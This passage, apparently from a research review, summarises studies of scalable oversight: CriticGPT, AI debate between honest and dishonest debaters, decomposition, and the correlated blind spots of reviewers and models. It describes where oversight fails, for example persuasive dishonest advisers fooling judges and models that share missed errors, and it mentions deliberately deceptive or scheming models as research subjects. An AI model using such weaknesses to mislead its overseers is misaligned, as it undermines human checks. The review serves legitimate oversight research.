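The critic did not significantly help contractors judge much harder programs. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, and could not run the code. ChatGPT could solve these problems only after many attempts, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the failed ones. This is a serious limitation, because judges need the most help with problems of this kind.

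CriticGPT found some errors that people had missed. It reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated only 6% of the flawless-rated answers that low. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, since the 24% covers only the answers it had objected to.

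### Debate

A judge who cannot tell a real fault from an invented one might benefit from hearing the opposing argument. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which answer is right. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software verified as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but only AI debaters.

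| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% |

Most of the human debaters belonged to a university debate team. When they argued for a wrong answer as a single adviser, they fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 debated poorly, often repeating quotations and failing to answer its opponent's points. Khan and colleagues got better arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the most persuasive. In their tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate because this helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, but a more persuasive single adviser made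 the judges less accurate.

Michael and colleagues examined the human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Better debaters might fix the first problem, but the dishonest debater would also be more skilled.

These results may not carry over to an expert's work. The judges lacked only the text of a story, and a few certified quotations could supply what they needed. Without certified quotations, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Debate can also easily outperform an adviser who is wrong half the time. A real assistant may be right far more often, and debate would then have to work better than just accepting the assistant's answer.

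In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers weighted the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge couldn't score well by accepting every solution.

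Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one gain shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. One judge worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one.

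Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. For problems like these, a single critique may be as useful as a full debate and cheaper to run.

People often have an opinion before they hear a debate, but the science-fiction questions largely ruled this out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with existing views on COVID-19. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus benefited most.

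There is also some evidence against the assumption that truth has a natural advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, AI models were equally persuasive whether they argued for a truth or a falsehood. Truth also gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. But the study had no opponent to challenge the false claims, and debate is designed to provide one.

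### Splitting a task into parts

If a question is too hard to judge as a whole, people might be able to judge smaller parts of it and combine the answers, an approach called decomposition. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider how well it would work for deciding whether a new AI model is safe to deploy. The evidence might include an experiment on a different model that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. Somebody would have to judge how much that experiment reveals about the new model.

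In a paper that reports no experiment, Bowkis and colleagues object that experts may disagree about the parts of a question just as they disagree about the whole. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies judged eight separate parts of quality and agreed poorly on all of them. Splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research.

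Small mistakes also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten judgements and a person gets each one right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only 60% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. If the person gets each one right 80% of the time, that falls to 11%.

Combining the parts is a separate problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing an aim of its own). The papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

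### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Adding reviewers has the same problem. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given error 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If they all miss the same errors, the figure is 30%, the same as with one reviewer.

Most real groups probably fall in between. The table assumes that some errors are invisible to everyone and that reviewers miss the rest independently. Each reviewer still misses 30% of all errors.

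| Errors that nobody in the group can see | Missed by two reviewers | Missed by three | Missed by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 21.3% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

When a group of three reviewers cannot see 20% of errors, adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind lowers the share of errors missed only from 20.2% to 20.0%. Adding an outsider who misses 60% of errors, independently of the group, lowers it to 12.1%. Someone from another field, or even a novice, could therefore be more useful than another specialist. The outsider will also raise false alarms, which somebody has to be able to recognise.

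Experts who trained together are likely to share some blind spots, as the fingerprint examiners did. Reading the same AI critique could create new shared ones. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read one AI critique of a research paper scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement may reflect the shared critique more than the paper's quality, though a trial on a single paper isn't enough to tell.

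An AI critic can miss the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or share an architecture. More accurate models also have more errors in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A stronger critic may therefore catch more errors overall, but the errors it misses may be harder for any other model to find.

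CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT used in its experiments started from the same partly trained model. CriticGPT still found many errors, so a critic can be useful even when it is related to the model it checks. But people had inserted or already noticed the bugs in its two main tests, so those tests could not measure how many of ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors both people and CriticGPT would miss.

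When two models agree that an answer is right, they may both be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) exposes some of these cases without an answer key by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must have made a mistake, but this check would miss a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

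### Do experts or novices gain more?

None of these experiments gave the same aid to experts and novices, so they can't show which group gains more. Evidence from routine use is also lacking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

Novices have more room to improve, but experts should be better at rejecting a critic's invented faults. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, provides some evidence on how skill matters. Crowd workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, however, the workers were right 71.3%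 of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the workers could see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. As the workers gained practice, even the search results and passages stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. This suggests that more skilled judges benefit less from this help. But practice at checking sentences differs from professional training, and experts might make better use of the same evidence.

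Specialists may defer too much as well. The computer scientists who judged research reports rarely kept their verdicts once they saw that a model disagreed.

Bowman and colleagues excluded two people who outperformed the model on their own. Their scores when using the model might have shown whether it could help a judge who was already stronger.
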